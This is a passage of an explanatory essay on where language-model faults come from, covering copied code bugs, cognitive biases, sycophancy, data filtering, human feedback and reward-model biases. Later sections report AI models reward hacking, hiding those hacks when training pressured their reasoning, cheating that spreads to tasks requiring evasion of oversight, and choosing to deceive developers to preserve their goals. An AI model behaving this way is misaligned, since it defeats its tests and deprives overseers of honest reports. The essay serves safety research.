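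A related test used example sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum that broke the sequence. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. A model can also switch between right and wrong answers to the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people give the intuitive answer of 10 cents, as the model does when it is wrong. These experiments show that models rely on shortcuts and that one of their errors resembles a human one, but they don't trace any answer to text that people wrote.

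### Careless code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, describes an experiment much like the example of the three flawed functions. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 programming problems, with errors such as counting one step too far. Before each of 158 new tasks, they showed Codex three solved problems, either all correct or all subtly wrong.

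Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt had bugs than when they were correct, so the worse code wasn't the best it could do. The gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Unfamiliar input may have thrown it off, but the researchers think this unlikely because public code is full of such bugs. The experiment shows that Codex copies flaws from its prompt. This fits the idea that it learned from pretraining to match the quality of the surrounding code, but the researchers didn't vary the training text, so the experiment can't show that directly.

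A later result is weaker evidence than it appears that models become careless to match careless code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models half-finished programs. On one set of problems, the success rate was 41% to 55% when the first half was sound and 0.5% to 3% when it contained a potential bug. But in 90% of cases, the models' usual completion was the same with or without the potential bug, so most of these failures came from not reacting to the bug rather than from matching its carelessness.

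Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) come closest to a direct comparison with human programmers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They found 153 places in open-source C and C++ projects where a developer had introduced a security flaw, removed everything from the flaw onwards, and let Copilot, a coding assistant based on Codex, continue. Copilot reproduced the developer's flaw about 33% of the time, reproduced the later fix about 25% of the time, and wrote something else in the remaining cases.

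Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but the comparison is lopsided because they chose only places where the human had made a mistake. Their 33% figure is more interesting as a sign of copying, since it counts how often Copilot made the same mistake at the same point. Copilot was also more likely to reproduce older flaws, which would fit training on code from before the fixes became common. But its training data was public code that may have included both the flawed and fixed versions of these files, and some flaws are easy to make independently. The results therefore show more than a general resemblance to human code, but they don't trace any flaw to its source.

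Current agents write working code far more often than they write code that is also secure. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task describes what the software should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests check whether the code works and attack it. Six leading agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, which did best on security, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

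Other tests find lower failure rates, partly because they use different tasks. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven somewhat older models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the outputs on average. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that leading agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in the SusVibes benchmark, and that security improved with general capability across thirteen current models.

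These figures measure how insecure the code is but don't identify the cause. Wu and colleagues picked projects in which people had made a serious mistake, so an agent that fails does so on a project where at least one human developer also failed. But their agents almost never secured code when the right protection depended on a policy that the task didn't state. In such cases the agent may lack information, as with the icy bridge, and even a model trained only on flawless code could fail.

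### Decision biases

People also make predictable mistakes in decisions. For instance, they give a higher estimate after hearing a high number, even an irrelevant one. Language models show many of the same biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage of training these biases come from. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instructions and answers that developers had used to fine-tune them. They trained each model on each set separately, with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

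Each bias score compares answers to a neutral question with answers to one that contains the misleading element. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the direction humans show, 0 is no bias, and a negative score is a bias in the opposite direction. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data did, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly models fall into groups, grouping them by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. The same pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

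Neither grouping is tight, but the experiment gives real evidence that much of the pattern originates in pretraining. It doesn't show that the models copied it from human writers. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, and either could account for the difference. Itzhak and colleagues' own figures for the original models make a simple copying story awkward:

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
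|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a certain gain | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by belief | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by belief | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The pretrained models were barely biased on these three measures, and fine-tuning brought the biases out. On two of the measures, OLmo showed the opposite of the human bias after fine-tuning. Most versions of OLMo kept the reversal even after training on T5's instruction data, so it seems to come from pretraining, but it can't be a copy of what people usually do.

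Text about human decisions often reports what people prefer, and such reports can influence a model's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either. They followed the reported preference in 37.5% of sessions when doing so did not reduce the expected payoff, and in 17.0% when it halved the expected payoff.

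In the next study, the models learned that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Since the currencies are worth the same, this preference shows only that people like more money. The models still leaned towards Tenits about as strongly as before.

The researchers also tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. They told the models about a fictitious experiment in which people were either averse to losses or drawn to risk, and the models' own choices shifted to match. The shift was almost the same whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43.

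In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o summaries of real scientific papers. Without a summary, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After the summary of a review that found a ratio of 1.96 in people, its ratio was 1.79. After a summary that reported a ratio of 1.07, it was 1.04. The review that reported 1.96 described loss aversion as a disproportionate tendency, so criticising a behaviour in a text doesn't necessarily stop a model from adopting it.

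Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on human biases could become self-fulfilling in this way. The studies show copying, because the models' choices followed the reported behaviour when it changed. But the models were given the reports in the prompt, and whether the same reports have this effect during pretraining, among billions of other documents, remains untested. In the last study, the prompt also told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model given only a paper about how people gamble might reasonably interpret the task as predicting what people would choose.

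Copying may also be only part of the explanation. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that models have acquired human biases, and that these are often stronger in the models than in the people who wrote the text. Copying could still produce this difference, since a model that always gives the most common answer exaggerates any majority habit, as in the stop sign example.

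They also point to biases that are harder to explain as copying. Models favor text written by language models over text written by people, and in selection tasks they can develop biases about invented social groups. Human text is an unlikely source of either bias. Some biases that look like human prejudice may therefore have arisen during learning or use.

### Flattery

Assistants often back down when a user disagrees, even if the user offers no new evidence. Researchers usually attribute this to post-training, in which people or other models rate answers and may reward agreement. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested this explanation on 741 saved model versions from 30 lines of development, including 504 from partway through pretraining.

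In one trial, a narrator has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every version started from the same answer. The user then stated the opposite opinion, asked something like "Are you sure?", or made a neutral remark. Their measure of giving way to a stated opinion is

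$$S=\frac12\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing})-\text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

Here *r* is the planted verdict and "flip" is the probability that the model abandons it. Subtracting the neutral case is essential because a model can abandon the verdict when its answer is merely unsteady, which isn't flattery. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a remark that put no pressure on it.

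Most model lines already gave way before post-training, but the tendency began at different points. For OLMo-3 7B, *S* rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instructions and answers to the training data. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from the earliest version tested. Apertus 8B hardly gave way until fine-tuning, when *S* rose from 0.10 to 0.27, although its pretraining text had included some instruction-style material. Post-training then raised or lowered *S*, typically by about 0.11.

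Post-training had much more influence on which questions a model gave way on. In models that went through supervised fine-tuning, the finished model's pattern formed mostly during that stage and the next, which trains on preferences between answers. On the peanut story, a user's opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed answer from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant, which started from the same pretrained model.

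This doesn't necessarily conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning. They compared whole profiles of biases, while Huang and Cai looked at individual questions and controlled for the model's answers without pressure. Pretraining could set a general tendency while later training determines where it appears.

The study shows when the behaviour appears, but not that models copied it from people. New examples of assistants deferring to users could explain the sudden rise in OLMo-3, but the training text, the method and the amount of training all change between versions, and Huang and Cai don't isolate any one cause. So far, a pretrained model's flattery is only known to resemble that of people who would rather agree than argue.

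### Recorded play and computer work

Some models learn from records of what people did, much as the company's car does. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) used behaviour cloning on recordings of language games to train agents that move and speak. The researchers kept separate recordings for the player who sets a task and the player who carries it out. An agent that learned from both without being told its role would have to infer it from context, as a language model has to infer who is writing.

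The clearest measurements of copied habits come from chess. A list of chess moves is text, but it records exactly what the players did. The Maia networks made different mistakes depending on the strength of the players they learned from. Such evidence is missing for most faults in language models. It is available in chess because thousands of people reach the same positions, and a program can check whether each move was a mistake.

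Models trained on recordings of people using computers could pick up similar habits, such as clicking through a security warning without looking at it. Manuals and forum posts mostly advise people to take warnings seriously, while screen recordings show what people do, which may be to dismiss them. To measure the effect, researchers could train one agent on recordings of cautious users and another on recordings of hasty ones, then compare how many warnings each agent dismisses.

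Models don't always learn the good habits in demonstrations. *SecureVibe* (2026) fine-tuned a coding agent on records of programming sessions whose results had passed both functional and security tests. The agent completed more tasks, but it did not reliably write more secure code. The paper concludes that the agent had learned to mimic the steps that make software work, without the awareness of security. It did better when the training also spelled out how to plan for security and test for it. The records alone probably fell short because the precautions take up only a few steps in a long session, so an agent can match the record closely and still leave them out.

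## Removing what pretraining absorbed

A car company can send out a careful driver to record full stops, but a language model's developer can't ask millions of authors to rewrite what they published. The developer can still choose which texts the model copies and correct what the model writes afterwards. These remedies correspond to selecting demonstrations and interactive correction, though they work somewhat differently on text.

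### Filtering or labelling the text

Suppose again that 100 passages complete a sentence, 70 with a myth and 30 with the truth. A classifier approves 90% of the true passages and mistakenly approves 10% of the myths. That leaves 27 true passages and 7 myths, so a model trained only on these gives the truth a probability of 27/34, or 79%, instead of 30%.

The developer could instead keep all 100 passages and label each one "good" or "bad". The model learns how both kinds continue, and the developer puts the "good" label in front of every prompt. The model again gives the truth 79%, but it has also learned whatever else it could from the 66 rejected passages.

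Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared these methods in small models with 124 million parameters. Programs scored the training text for offensive content, personal information or badly formatted code. The researchers also tried weighting, in which a segment *x* with score *R*(*x*) counts in proportion to

$$w(x)=\exp\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

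This is a softer version of the weights that Sojib and colleagues gave to robot demonstrations. A smaller β makes the weights more unequal.

Labelling gave the best overall balance between clean output and general ability. It cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same labels. However, the same program labelled the text and scored the results, so the test would miss any fault the program missed.

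Filtering has a less obvious drawback. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. After the usual safety training, all the models complied with few harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which had nothing to do with safety, and tested them again:

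| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of milder harmful text | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| Also lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Also warning tags inside harmful text | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues found that training a model only on the safest text made it less safe. They think a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. Pomerleau's driving network had a similar problem. The human driver it learned from stayed in the middle of the road, so it had no examples of how to recover after drifting.

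The tags can also be used to steer the output. As the model writes, a search procedure checks how likely a warning tag is to come next and discards the half of the candidate continuations where one is most likely. The result in the last row may therefore be due as much to this check as to what the model learned.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, an overlapping team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training text. They also trained a model on safe text alone, and it was again the least safe pretrained model. Starting at 20% or 60% worked best with ordinary sampling, while starting at 0% worked best with the search procedure.

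### Giving the model better examples

No human author has been an AI system facing shutdown, so a model asked to act as an AI assistant may draw on stories and articles about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.

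The researchers had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in scenarios similar to those in some of the questions. They generated none for the other questions, so they could test whether the effect carried over to them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
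| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% and 51% may mostly show that these models had no firm preference. The fall to 9% is much clearer. Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, even though the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text.

Much of the effect survived later training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, versus 34% for the unfiltered model. The model pretrained with extra bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, so bad text in pretraining doesn't always make the finished model worse. Good examples lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.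 The researchers trained only one model per condition.

Tice and colleagues also found that developers could add the examples late. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the examples appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% of the time when they appeared only in the last 1%.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents, with each comment evaluating the content against a written set of values. In models with 3 billion parameters, adding comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than adding the same comments only at the end. In a smaller model trained on less text, the gap was about 4 points. Adding comments only at the end was enough to help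 the model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals.

The studies used different kinds of text and different tests, which may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' documents described scenarios much like the test questions, so adding a small amount late in training may have been enough. Minder and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas that were less similar to anything in the training data.

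Minder and colleagues also fine-tuned their finished models on chemistry lessons, which raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early comments gave no clear protection, a less encouraging result than Maini and colleagues found with maths problems. The models with early comments kept their lead on the moral dilemmas, though their choices got worse. Mixing in one of the original safety examples for every 20 chemistry samples brought the success rate back to about 2%. DAgger similarly keeps its old data when it adds new corrections.

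### Correcting what the model writes

Filtering changes what a model copies, but the finished model also has to continue from its own words. Learning from human feedback corrects the model on text it has written itself:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.
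5. People compare some of the new answers, and the process repeats.

The reward model links scores to preferences with the same formula that T-REX used for ranked demonstrations, but the examples come from a different source. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes training preference models on human feedback about samples from the policy. Direct preference optimisation uses the comparisons to adjust the language model without a separate reward model.

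Correction is safer with text than with cars, because a model can finish a bad answer in training without hurting anyone. But a comparison between two answers gives less information than a DAgger label. If both answers repeat a myth, the person has to prefer one that contains it. Each comparison also covers hundreds of tokens without showing which were wrong.

On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger because another model, the teacher, supplies a correction at every token:

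1. The student model writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and calculates, at each point, how probable it would have made the student's next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student writes new answers, and the teacher grades those.

A common version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

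where π_S is the student, π_T the teacher, *x* the prompt and *y* the student's answer. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, that token adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. Training on the teacher's own answers would be plain behaviour cloning, and would rarely show the student how to continue after one of its own mistakes.

The developers of Beam, a language model, combined filtering with this kind of correction. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they trained one teacher by large-scale reinforcement learning and another for safety, then used on-policy distillation to train a single model from both.

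A teacher that also learned from human code can share the student's faults. If the student has just written three flawed functions, the teacher may assign a fairly high probability to a fourth flaw, because the first three suggest a careless author. It would then correct the student too little.

### Faults of raters and learned rewards

Human raters can introduce faults too, even through very slight preferences. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) found that Meta's pretrained Llama model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words when continuing scientific abstracts, while the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. They then showed people pairs of abstracts with similar content, one of which had more of the words that post-training had made common. People preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

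Reinforcement learning can greatly exaggerate such a small preference. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

In the T-REX formula, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. If the starting model uses both wordings equally often, the trained model uses the preferred one 72% of the time when β is 0.1, and 99% when β is 0.02.

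Juzek and Ward's experiment doesn't prove that this happened to Llama, because the two versions differ in other ways and the participants weren't Meta's raters. The researchers recruited 400 participants in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, but excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks. Feedback brings a model closer to its raters, who may want different things from users, as the researchers also point out.

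A reward model can also get its raters' preferences wrong. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping other qualities as constant as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers. Across all five features, the preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

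One reason may be that in the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it was better in other ways. A reward model can then learn to reward jargon itself, much as a driving policy can learn to brake in response to the dashboard light. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Testing the reward model on more ordinary comparisons might not expose this, because jargon would still accompany the better answers. Reinforcement learning would expose it, since the language model could add jargon without improving anything else.

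Some developers use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead. These judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. Like filming a robot's tasks from swapped viewpoints, this separates the cue from the real reason. The model's disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, so much of the problem remained. The human comparison covered only 100 pairs per feature.

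### When training teaches silence

Some faults that appear in training don't come from human text or raters. One is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by writing code that detects the tests instead of solving the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google analysed to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. During it, terms related to hacking became 61% less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for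 every 100 hacks at the start.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the model's silence about hacking, but it doesn't show that it caused the additional hacks.

The model may have learned from human text what cheating is, but it didn't copy these hacks from people. Signs of hacking became more common during training, and the pressure on the model's reasoning taught it to mention hacks less. Removing careless or dishonest authors from the pretraining text would not have removed that incentive.

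### Is imitation the safer method?

Cases like this support an argument for relying on imitation as much as possible. An imitator assigns low probability to anything its demonstrators rarely did, so its behaviour should stay fairly close to human conduct. Engineers can also look for its likely faults in the recordings. A system trained to maximise reward may find a violation that nobody demonstrated, as when the Q\*bert policy scored by making an enemy jump off the edge.

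Developers try to get both benefits by penalising distance from the starting model, but this protection can fail abruptly. Suppose that on a hard task every honest attempt scores 0 and a hack scores 1, and that the starting model hacks once in a million attempts. By the formula above, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the best policy's rate of hacking from about 2% to 99.8%.

Some evidence suggests that imitation strongly shapes a finished model. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, as a stage with a large influence on the safety of Google's Gemini models. Huang and Cai found something similar for flattery. In five models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the questions on which the model gave in to the user resembled those of the pretrained model much more than in models that had been fine-tuned.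 That may be only because the reinforcement learning rewarded skills unrelated to flattery. Fine-tuning's influence can also make a model's behavior worse.

Imitation can spread a small fault into situations the demonstrations never covered. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned to cheat by imitation alone, from examples where the harm was minor. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would cause serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When the examples came only from tasks without oversight, cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the habit to spread.

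Human conduct is also a poor standard where most people share a fault. A system that imitates typical drivers rolls through stop signs, and one that imitates typical programmers writes insecure code. Rewarding the system for full stops or for passing security tests can make it better than its demonstrators. In Lu and colleagues' driving tests, systems trained with both imitation and reward had fewer failures on the hardest drives than systems trained with either alone.

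Developers may also be able to reduce reward hacking without giving up reinforcement learning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That counts against the idea that training for reward must produce more and more cheating. But Google's experience suggests measuring this progress by what models do, since a model that stops mentioning its hacks may still be hacking.

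The case for imitation seems strongest when good demonstrators have faced the same situations as the system, and weakest when they share a bad habit or have never been in its position. Better pretraining text could help in both of the weak cases, but only if its effects last. Minder and colleagues note that nobody has yet established whether the values they installed would persist through reinforcement learning, on which some developers now spend about as much computing power as on pretraining.
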